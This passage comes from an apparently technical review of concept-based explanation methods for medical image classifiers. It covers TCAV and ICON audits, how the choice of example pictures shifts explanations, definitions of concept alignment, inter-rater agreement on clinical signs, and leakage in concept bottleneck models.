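TCAV goes further than a probe because its sensitivity is the result of such a test for a very small change. However, the direction of that change comes from a probe and can be wrong. If the rulers in the auditor's photographs mostly lie next to lesions with streaks, the probe may use both units to recognise rulers. Its direction for rulers might then be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "rulers" would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 even though the model ignores rulers.

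In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of error on purpose. They trained a skin-cancer network on pictures that never showed the outline of a microscope lens, so the network cannot have learned to rely on it. They then audited the network with photographs in which they had added the outline to some of the melanomas, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the outline still rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes, and two scores based on concept activation vectors remained high throughout.

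Janizek and colleagues report a more favourable result for sensitivity scores. They trained models on pictures of simple shapes in which one feature was strong evidence against a given answer, then audited them with pictures in which that feature tended to occur with the answer. A method that only compares concepts with outputs got the direction of the feature's effect right 18% of the time, and their sensitivity score 92%. This is compatible with Rane and colleagues' result, because the models trained on shapes did use the feature and the score only had to show the direction of its effect, whereas in Rane and colleagues' test the score should have been close to zero. Sensitivity scores may therefore be better at showing how a model uses a concept than at showing that it doesn't use one. Janizek and colleagues' scores also failed for position, such as left or right, which a saliency map shows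 well.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, tries to avoid false alarms by analysing all the concepts together, along with the correct answer. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into shares:

1 = (shares of all the concepts) + (share of the correct answer) + (unexplained share)

If two concepts overlap, the one more strongly linked to the activations gets the whole overlap. In the test with the unseen artefact, ICON gave the artefact a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. Following the shares from layer to layer also shows whether a network uses a concept or only contains it. The artefact was present in the early layers of the clean network because it was visible in the pictures, but it disappeared before the output. In a network trained to rely on the artefact, its share stayed large right up to the output.

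The researchers also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe pointed to sex, body mass index and several other concepts, while ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the apparent signs of drinking in the brain were probably sex differences.

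The retraining is stronger evidence than the shares, because ICON itself only describes correlations and doesn't change the network. Its rule for overlaps may also hide a weaker concept that the model also uses. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. Changing the input, as Janizek and colleagues did with ink, is one of the most direct tests, because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the activations.

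### How the example pictures change the explanation

The auditor's choice of pictures can affect much more than a single artefact. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once using pictures from ADE20k and once using pictures from Pascal. Both collections contain everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects.

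One method explained each scene as a weighted sum of concepts. For a hockey arena, the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection, which names single units, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on which dataset was used. It named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

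For TCAV, the researchers compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts. A similarity of 1 would mean the vectors pointed in the same direction, and 0 would mean they were at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1, even though the vectors generally recognised their concepts well within their own collection. Two different vectors may still lead to similar TCAV scores, but an auditor can't assume they will. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the vectors differ because things appear more often in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

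They recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on. A hospital that buys a model may not be able to do this, because it often has no access to the training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested an assumption behind many explanations. If "bed" explains "bedroom", the network presumably recognises the bed first and uses it to recognise the room, so beds should be easier to recognise than bedrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's activations and measured performance by normalised average precision, which allows for some things being rarer than others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

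In one explanation, the five main concepts for a bathroom were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to recognise than the bathroom itself. The network may well identify bathrooms in some other way, and the concepts may just tend to be present in them. The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network had been trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier. However, using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference.

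In the third part of the study, 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at ten pictures. Most workers ticked which concepts on a list were present in each picture and chose which of four scenes they thought the model had predicted. Others saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
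|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the predictions that follow from the boxes the workers ticked. This accuracy was barely higher than with example pictures, and results varied widely between workers. The workers also learned how the trade-off between simplicity and correctness depends on an explanation's length, and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

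Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on what participants preferred. Their ability to recognise concepts fell most as the number rose from 8 to 16, so a shorter list would be better if accuracy matters. The participants were laypeople looking at everyday scenes, and dermatologists may recognise the signs of their own field faster and more reliably. The limit applies to what a person has to read, so a computer can still search 20,000 concepts, as in the audit that found the ink, and show the expert only those at the top of the list.

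### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated how much an auditor can miss by testing only the concepts on a list. They deliberately built faults into networks, including one that estimated age groups from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the training images of children before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background instead. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had placed in other groups and checked that the network reassigned more than 85% of them to the group linked to the signal.

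TCAV detected the fault when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only clinical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. A radiologist who checked only her usual list of signs would therefore have seen nothing wrong with a network that relied on the tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than saliency maps, which often highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. Later results from Rane and colleagues show that this advantage depends on the pictures used in the audit.

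They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model for classifying dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw TCAV scores, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. Half the conditions included a warning about possible faults. Without the warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, so the explanations made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for those who saw TCAV scores and stayed at 3 or 4 for everyone else.

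Only the TCAV users rejected the faulty model, and they did so only after someone had told them what might be wrong. This difference may be partly due to general suspicion, because the warning also lowered their median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3. The study supports using concept scores to check for a problem that users already suspect, but gives little reason to expect that the scores will help them notice one they don't.

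*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also published in 2022, disputes how general this negative result is. It proposes a common measure for all kinds of explanation when the fault is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the auditor less dependent on a good first guess.

Experts can look for parts of a model that the expected concepts don't explain. In an audit of a network for everyday photographs, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compared the parts of the network that mattered for the class "ox" with a list of phrases. Some important parts matched nothing on the list. The pictures that activated these parts showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tended to appear in the training pictures of oxen. The share of a model's output that ICON leaves unexplained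 can serve as a similar warning. In a model that estimated age from brain scans, ICON could not attribute about 22% of the variation in the output to age or any of the 30 concepts tested. A concept may be missing from the list, though the unexplained share doesn't show which one, or the network may store a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture.

Other methods generate their list of concepts from the data. *S²COPE* (2026) produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" from photographs of skin lesions, without being given any names of artefacts. Coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions in these photographs, so a model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) cuts out the audio segments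 that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to collect the recurring concepts for people to review. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues use a generative model to change a picture in ways that affect the classifier's answer, and medical experts describe the changes in their own terms.

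Language models have also begun to do part of the expert's work. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) looks for shortcuts in detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A sparse autoencoder supplies 12,288 features, and the researchers keep the 120 that best separate X-rays with the condition from those without. A language model then rates how likely each feature is to be a cue that is not itself evidence of the disease. In one version, the researchers tell the language model to look for tubes and drains, and in the other they give it no hint about the kind of cue.

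With methods like these, an auditor no longer has to suspect a particular fault in advance, but someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears on the list. Most of this later evidence is about what the methods can find, and it doesn't establish whether users like those in Adebayo and colleagues' study would notice the fault without a warning.

### Testing results instead of reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that testing a medical model's results is a better way to validate it than explaining it. Good performance on enough patients, including patients from hospitals that did not contribute to its training, is direct evidence that a model works. Much of the evidence on concept audits supports their caution. Explanations can change with the example pictures, or attribute a result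 to an artefact the network has never seen. Counting wrong diagnoses doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the network.

The usual reply is that a test reveals only faults that affect the results on the test data. For example, doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. If most of the affected patients in the test data already have a drain, the model will appear accurate but may fail on undiagnosed patients, who don't have a drain yet. Testing at a second hospital may not reveal this fault, since doctors there use drains too.

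Testers can find this fault by testing the model separately on patients without drains, but they have to suspect the drain first and have enough such patients. A concept audit can give them a reason to suspect it, and edited pictures can replace some of the cases missing from the data. In the audit of the binge-drinking model, the concept shares suggested that the model relied on sex, and a test of accuracy on balanced data then supported the finding.

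The disagreement is narrower than the title of Ghassemi and colleagues' paper suggests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor medical systems for flaws and biases. Neither side has shown that an audit can replace a test of the model's results. A model that relies only on the right signs can still weigh them badly, and a list of concepts won't show how many patients it misdiagnoses.

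## When does a model's concept mean what the expert means?

In Janizek and colleagues' audit of skin-lesion models, the direction named "purpura/petechiae" mostly tracked ink on the skin instead of bleeding. To test for such mismatches, researchers need to define concept alignment precisely.

Marconato and colleagues give the most exact definition available. They treat the model and the person as two observers of the same world. Properties of the world, such as the shape of a lesion and the position of the lamp, produce a photograph. The model turns the photograph into variables, and the person turns it into concepts. The person's concepts need not match the properties that produced it. A colour-blind observer can't see some differences between wavelengths, and most people who judge an apple by its redness don't know the biology that ripened it. Marconato and colleagues therefore compare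 the model's concepts with a particular person's vocabulary rather than with a complete scientific description of the world.

### The name-transfer game

One definition of when a model's concept matches an expert's is based on a simple game. Suppose a dermatologist has a panel of knobs, each controlling one property she has a word for, such as a lesion's colour or the number of streaks in it. A screen shows the model's variables, which have no names yet. When she turns the knob for streaks, the lesion changes and the model processes the new picture. If one variable changes with this knob and stays the same when she turns the others, she can name it "streaks". If it also changes when she turns other knobs, or changes erratically, she can't tell what to call it.

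To name the variables of a trained network, researchers usually collect pictures with annotated concepts and look for variables that match the annotations. This is a weaker test than changing one property at a time.

For a variable to earn a name, it has to meet two conditions. Let *M* be the variable's reading, *G* the property that it is supposed to follow, and *N* random noise that has nothing to do with the picture's other properties. Then it must be possible to write

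*M* = *μ*(*G*, *N*)

for some function *μ*, such that:

1. *M* depends on only one human concept. As long as *G* stays fixed, *M* does not change when someone forcibly changes any other property.
2. *M* changes with that concept in one direction. Whenever *g*′ is greater than *g*, the average of *μ*(*g*′, *N*) is greater than the average of *μ*(*g*, *N*), or else it is always smaller.

A model's concept is aligned with a person's if it meets both conditions and is named after the property it tracks. The table gives invented readings for three variables that a developer might call "streaks".

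| Share of the lesion's border with streaks | A | B | C, no ruler in picture | C, ruler in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Variables A and B give the same readings with and without a ruler. They depend only on the streaks, so both meet the first condition. C rises steadily with the streaks but fails the first condition because it also responds to the ruler. A also meets the second condition, but B fails it because its readings go down, up and down again. Someone with the table could still work out the amount of streaks from B, since each reading occurs only once. But a dermatologist who sees B rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would naturally assume that the streaks had increased, when they had disappeared.

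The second condition allows a variable to be on a different scale from the person's concept, follow it along a curve, or fall as the concept rises. It also allows two variables to follow the same concept, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. If a property can only be present or absent, the condition requires only that the variable's average reading differ between the two cases, so the condition matters mainly for properties that come in degrees.

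### Why separate factors and accurate labels are not enough

Long before this definition, researchers tried to make networks interpretable through disentanglement, which means separating the factors that produce the data so that each variable carries information about at most one of them. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to their first condition. It can't guarantee alignment, because variable B in the table is perfectly disentangled and still misleading. In the worst case, a disentangled variable gives the same reading for several different amounts of streaks, so even someone with a table of its readings couldn't tell those amounts apart.

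A model's concept can also differ from the expert's despite high concept accuracy, meaning that the predicted concepts usually match their annotations. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test photographs show streaks. Doctors tend to measure suspicious lesions, so there is a ruler in 280 of these 300 photographs but in only 30 of the other 700. A variable that detects only rulers will match the annotations for streaks in the 280 photographs with both streaks and a ruler and the 670 with neither, which gives a concept accuracy of 95%. But the variable won't change if the dermatologist adds or removes streaks and leaves the rest of the photograph the same.

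Concept accuracy is measured on the photographs as they are, while alignment depends on what would happen if someone changed them. Streaks and rulers are correlated in this collection because both are common in photographs of suspicious lesions, but removing a ruler doesn't affect the streaks. Concept accuracy can also miss leakage, which is one way to violate the first condition.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines "alignment" less strictly, as the process of matching a model's concepts to a target user's by finding the parameters that best fit a set of correct concept values. The two definitions lead to the same result if the examples are varied enough. But if every lesion with streaks came with a ruler and no other lesion did, a ruler detector would fit the examples perfectly without detecting streaks.

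Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. To test the first, a researcher fixes one property, changes the others and records how much the variable changes. To test the second, they check whether larger changes in the property go with larger changes in the variable. A common shortcut tests both conditions at once by fitting a straight line between variables and concepts, but it wrongly gives a low score to a variable that follows its concept along a curve.

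All of these measurements are easy to make on computer-drawn shapes, because a program can change a shape's size and leave the rest of the picture alone. With real lesions, nobody can directly change the streaks alone. The nearest substitute is to edit the picture with a generative model, as Klotz and colleagues did when they added spots to birds' breasts, but the test's reliability then depends on the quality of the edits.

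Alignment would also save annotation work. Marconato and colleagues consider a case where the person's concepts are all yes-or-no properties that can change independently. If a network stores them in a scrambled form, recovering *l* concepts may take as many as 2ˡ annotated examples. If the network's variables are already aligned, about *l* examples are enough, because changing each concept once identifies the matching variable. For the ten concepts in the knee X-ray task, that would mean about ten examples instead of up to 1,024.

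### When concepts depend on each other

Properties are not always independent. Heating a piece of metal, for example, also changes its colour. The first condition still works here, because it concerns only what happens to a variable while its own property stays fixed. The variable for colour may change when the metal heats up, provided that it changes because the colour has changed.

A model can also use several variables for one group of concepts. A person might describe an object's position as so far across and so far up, while the model stores a distance and an angle. Neither of the model's variables matches either of the person's concepts, but the two pairs contain the same information. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend their definition to groups of variables. They require that a group in the model depend on only one group of human concepts and that the person be able to follow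 how one translates into the other. The position example may pass this test, but a group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky probably would not. They leave the question of which translations people can follow to user studies.

Even when a model's concepts are well aligned with the expert's, the model may lack the links between them. Suppose someone directly raises a model's value for the temperature of a piece of metal. If nothing in the model connects temperature to colour, the colour value will stay the same, although anyone who knows about hot metal would expect it to change.

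Two recent papers also treat relations between concepts as a separate problem. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) points out that a model may have the right concepts but combine them in ways too complex for people to follow, so it adds a second requirement for the rules that connect them. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini and Banerji (2026) study cases where a concept missing from the list makes the relations between the listed ones inconsistent with one another. In their experiments, adding the missing concept to an interpretable model reorganized how the model represented the other concepts and brought it closer to human reasoning.

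### Two vocabularies that fit equally well

A model can give the right answer for every picture and still have its concept names swapped. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is even. They call a model interpretable to a user if translating its answer into the user's words always gives the same result as translating its concepts first and having the user work out the answer from them.

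In their example, the model's concepts have Latin names, "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one), and its answer is "par" (even). For the digits 0 and 1, the concepts and answer could have the following values.

| Digit in the picture | "nulla" | "unum" | "par" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an English speaker translates "nulla" as "one", "unum" as "zero" and "par" as "even", both routes agree for each digit. The translation works, but it swaps the meanings of the first two words. When the model is shown a zero, a Latin speaker who relied on the names would think it had seen a one and called it even. No one could detect this mistake from the answers, because the model's rule contains the same swap as its names.

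Here the Latin speaker would at least notice the mistake, because everybody knows that the number one is odd. A dermatologist may not notice a mistake if two signs of similar importance have swapped names, or if nobody is sure how a sign relates to the diagnosis.

The swapped variables also satisfy both of Marconato and colleagues' conditions, since each responds reliably to one digit. Only their names are wrong, and one round of the name-transfer game would correct them. Barbiero and colleagues note that the right names can't be identified from such data without additional information. Developers can supply this information before training, by annotating the concepts, or afterwards, by showing the model some zeros and renaming whichever variable responds. Features that an algorithm discovers without labels always need to be checked after training in this way.

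But examples don't settle every doubt about meaning. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and every rabbit the linguist ever sees will fit all three. No knob can separate these meanings either, because nobody can add a rabbit to a scene without adding its parts.

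This kind of doubt is harmless for a doctor, because meanings that apply to exactly the same cases lead to the same decisions. The danger arises when two properties occur together in the examples but not always. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. Testing it on a picture of a wolf on grass would be enough to reveal the error.

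*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes a model meant to make such checks easier. Ordinary bottleneck models give users no way to inspect what a learned concept refers to, so this one ties its concepts to visual prototypes and lists the pairs in a table. If the prototype for "streaks" contained a ruler, a dermatologist could see it. How well this works will depend on the prototypes. Marconato and colleagues note that earlier prototype-based models sometimes matched arbitrary mixtures of foreground and background that nobody could name.

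### Whose meaning counts?

The definition compares a model with one person's vocabulary, so the same model can be aligned for a doctor but not for her patient. Two people can also use the same word for different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of "motion", which includes changes of quality for an Aristotelian physicist but concerns the mechanics of moving bodies for a Newtonian.

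Their position paper, which is about AI in general, argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can usefully compare values. Its practical goal is for talking to an AI system to work as well as talking to another person. Researchers would first measure how far people share a concept with each other, then require the machine to share it at least as much. They would need stronger evidence for a machine, because it lacks the body and the experiences that let us assume another person means roughly what we mean by "apple".

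For medical signs, some of these measurements already exist. They usually take the form of a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In Widell and Lidén's *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs* (2020), two chest radiologists looked for named patterns in 126 scans. They found honeycombing (clusters of small air-filled cysts) in an average of 27 scans each. Readers who marked that many scans at random would agree on about 66.3% of scans, mostly because both would leave the same ones unmarked. The radiologists agreed on 118 scans, or 93.7%, so kappa is (0.937 − 0.663) ÷ (1 − 0.663) = 0.81.

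*Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) compared how five dermatologists assessed 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. One dermatologist had more than ten years of experience with such images, and two had less than five.

| Named sign | Experts compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 5 dermatologists | 0.55 |
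| Streaks or pseudopods | 5 dermatologists | 0.45 |
| Atypical pigment network | 5 dermatologists | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 5 dermatologists | 0.35 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 5 dermatologists | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 5 dermatologists | 0.05 |
| Honeycombing | 2 radiologists | 0.81 |
| Ground glass (hazy areas) | 2 radiologists | 0.44 |
| Intralobular lines | 2 radiologists | 0.28 |

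Kappa depends on how common a sign is in the sample, so small differences between the rows mean little. The radiologists agreed on 101 scans for ground glass and 101 for intralobular lines, but the lines were rarer, so agreement by chance was more likely and kappa was lower. The range is still wide, though, and the dermatologists' agreement on structureless brown areas was close to chance. Even for streaks it was only moderate. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues suggest that the simple checklists written for non-experts should contain only signs that most dermatologists can easily identify. That advice would also suit a developer choosing concepts for a bottleneck model.

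Agreement also depends on who rates the images. In *Interobserver agreement regarding the Fleischner Society diagnostic criteria for usual interstitial pneumonia*, kappa for honeycombing was 0.81 among chest radiologists but 0.69 among all raters. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* (2026) compared six examiners' assessments of salivary gland tumours. Their kappa was 0.62 for the tumour's boundary but 0.27 for echogenicity, which is how bright the tissue looks. Between pairs of examiners, kappa for echogenicity ranged from 0.11 to 0.79, so some pairs seem to have nearly shared the concept while others hardly did.

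### What disagreement does to alignment

Experts' annotations can have a low kappa even when the experts mean the same thing by a word. Two dermatologists might rank lesions in the same order from fewest to most streaks, but one may need far fewer streaks to write "streaks present". They would then disagree about many lesions, although a single variable that rises with the amount of streaks could be aligned with both. If one of them also counts as streaks some structures that the other calls globules, they have two concepts with the same name, and no variable can be fully aligned with both. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from yes-or-no annotations, but asking experts to rank lesions would help.

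Sometimes the sign is hard to see. Widell and Lidén suggest this is true of intralobular lines, because slight scarring can look like poorly inflated lung when the patient is lying on their back. Their two radiologists worked in the same department and used the same terms, so they were less likely to define the sign differently. Their figures may still be too favourable, because one of the two had selected the scans and unclear cases may have been left out.

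Developers often resolve disagreement among experts by majority vote, which gives each training example a single label but hides how many experts objected. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions. At least five of them agreed on the diagnosis in 90.9% of cases, but all eight agreed in only 53.5%. The study measured agreement on diagnoses, but votes on named signs raise the same problem. A model trained on such votes learns the panel's concept, which may not match that of any doctor who later uses the model.

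Marconato and colleagues would rather collect annotations from the person who will use the model. To limit the work, they suggest training the model on general annotations first and then adjusting it with a few from that person. This could suit a specialist who works alone. In a clinic, however, each dermatologist's version of the model might define "streaks" slightly differently, so two colleagues comparing explanations for the same patient would mean different things by the word. A shared concept with a written definition and example pictures may serve them better, even if it matches each dermatologist's own understanding less exactly.

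People can also clear up misunderstandings as they talk, which a finished bottleneck model cannot do. If one person is thinking of a red apple and the other of a green one, a short remark is enough to settle it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore want AI systems to adjust their concepts in conversation as well as learn them beforehand, but they offer no experiment showing that this works. They also point out that the usual way of training on human feedback rewards behaviour, and nobody knows exactly how it changes a system's concepts.

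### How much alignment does an explanation need?

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since a doctor who is distracted, confused or faced with too much information can misread an explanation even if all its concepts are aligned. They consider how an explanation is presented about as important as what it contains, but leave interface design to others.

They also concede that alignment need not be perfect. People often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so a small mismatch will seldom matter, and how much is acceptable can depend on the application. Only the concepts that appear in explanations need to be aligned, and perhaps only the values that occur there. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its "red" has to match the user's, but its "blue" doesn't, because no explanation will mention a blue apple.

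The task is more manageable for experts if they don't have to check everything a model has learned. A clinic whose skin lesion model uses two concepts, "streaks" and "irregular network", could check only those two, on the kinds of lesion it normally sees. The clinic would have to repeat the check if it bought a new camera or began to photograph lesions next to a ruler, because the check covers only the conditions under which it was done.

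## How can a correctly named concept carry the wrong content?

Suppose the clinic's check fails, and the model's value for "streaks" changes although the streaks have not. The name may still fit what the value mostly follows, so renaming it won't help. The right repair depends on the cause. Information from elsewhere in the picture may have affected the value, or the model may be using the wrong part of the picture. Training may also have rewarded a wrong concept because it led to right answers, and sometimes the annotations were wrong.

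### Leakage

Experts usually annotate a concept as present or absent, but a bottleneck model can give it any value between 0 and 1, so the value can also carry other information. Marconato and colleagues discuss an example from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi and colleagues, 2022), in which a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Both animals have tails and fur, so the concepts should be useless. But suppose the encoder gives "fur" a value of about 0.97 for cats and 0.91 for dogs (these numbers are invented). Both values count as "fur present", so concept accuracy is perfect, yet a predictor with a threshold of 0.94 can tell the animals apart, and its explanation would attribute the distinction to fur.

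Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept values help with a task for which they should be useless:

leakage = (best average log-likelihood with the concept values) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct answer. If there are as many cats as dogs, a predictor with no information gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average log-likelihood in base 2 is −1. If the fur values let a predictor always give the correct answer a probability of 1, its average is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit. If they only let it give its answer a probability of 0.9, and it were right nine times out of ten, its average would be −0.47 and the leakage would be 0.53 bits. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero if the values contain no information about properties outside the named concepts,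 so concepts that meet their conditions for alignment can't leak.

In most real tasks, the concepts are supposed to help predict the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore says that a concept's value leaks if it reveals more about the answer, or about another concept, than the correct annotation would. The value for "streaks" may predict melanoma, because streaks do, but it should not predict melanoma better than the correct annotation for streaks does.

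Leakage occurred in a simple experiment with dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn pictures that each show one white shape on a black background. An encoder learned to recognise shape and size from completely annotated pictures, all with the shape in the centre. The researchers then froze the encoder and moved the shapes towards the edges. Using only the encoder's values for shape and size, a predictor did better than chance at identifying whether a shape was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. The encoder had never had to learn to ignore position, because position didn't vary during training. The same could happen to a skin-lesion model if its training photographs all show the lesion in the middle. Marconato and colleagues recommend detecting unfamiliar pictures and processing them separately.

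Leakage also occurs when the encoder was trained without the answers to the task. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes a test by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) in which a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It had only two concepts, "is four" and "is five", and the researchers removed all fours and fives from the training data. Both concepts were then always false, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. This is probably because other digits resemble a four or a five to different degrees. If a nine gets a slightly higher value for "is four" than a two does, the predictor can use the difference. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) also found leakage in a similar test on jointly trained models, in which they removed concepts step by step.

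### Is rounding the remedy?

Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to using continuous values for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues disagree and attribute it to the encoder, which mixes the named property with others. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since a continuous value can hold extra information and the mixing supplies it. But they suggest different remedies. If the first explanation is right, developers could round every value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor.

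In the example with cats and dogs, rounding works because 0.97 and 0.91 both become 1. Rounding doesn't help if the extra information pushes a value across 0.5. For example, if an encoder misclassifies most squares near one corner as ellipses, the rounded value for "square" still reveals something about position.

Rounding can also change answers that had nothing wrong with them. In the earlier melanoma example (score = −1.9 + 3 × streaks + 2 × irregular network), the values 0.1 and 0.6 gave a probability of 0.40. Rounded to 0 and 1, they give a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52. If the clinic treats every lesion above 0.5 as suspicious, rounding changes this lesion's classification from not suspicious to suspicious.

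This alone does not prove leakage, because the unrounded values may reflect real uncertainty. Suppose 0.1 and 0.6 are accurate probabilities and the two signs occur independently. This lesion then has four possible combinations of signs.

| Streaks | Irregular network | Probability of this combination | Model's melanoma probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Absent | Present | 0.54 | 0.52 |
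| Present | Absent | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Present | Present | 0.06 | 0.96 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities in the third column, is 0.42. That is close to the model's original answer of 0.40, so in this case the rounding discarded real uncertainty about the signs and removed no leakage.

To look for leakage, a researcher could take only lesions that experts annotated as having no streaks and check whether the value for "streaks" still separates melanomas from harmless lesions. If it does, the result would still be ambiguous, because some of these lesions may have faint streaks that the experts didn't count. A more direct test is to change something other than the streaks, such as the lesion's position, and see whether the value changes.

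Marconato and colleagues' remedy is to keep the named properties separate from everything else. Their earlier model, GlanceNets, has two groups of variables. It uses only the named group to produce its answer, while the other group helps to reconstruct the picture and can hold properties such as position. Furby reports that the variables mixed fewer properties as the researchers annotated more concepts. Extra variables do not guarantee this separation, however, since Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a model extra outputs without labels and its named concepts still leaked.

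### Reading a concept from the wrong evidence

A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the picture. Furby trained bottleneck models on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used and traced each concept back to the pixels that contributed to it. The models got between 95% and 97% of the concepts right. Most of the concepts describe a single part of the bird, such as its wings or bill, but the contributing pixels were spread over the whole bird.

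To find out why, Furby generated correctly labelled pictures of three playing cards on random backgrounds. The model had to name the poker hand, using the individual cards as its concepts. When the cards came from a full deck, the evidence for each card lay almost entirely on that card. Another version used only 11 cards, always in the same six hands. The two and four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, so a model could detect either one and report both without making a mistake. In this version, the evidence spread to irrelevant parts of the picture.

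The same thing happened with chest X-rays. A model trained on 224,316 X-rays, with 13 annotated findings, mostly used the relevant regions of the images. Furby then made smaller sets in which the X-rays with findings all showed the same three, four or five findings, and models trained on these also used irrelevant regions. The smallest set had only 636 X-rays, so a shortage of data may have contributed, but that can't explain the playing-card results, since each version had 10,000 pictures.

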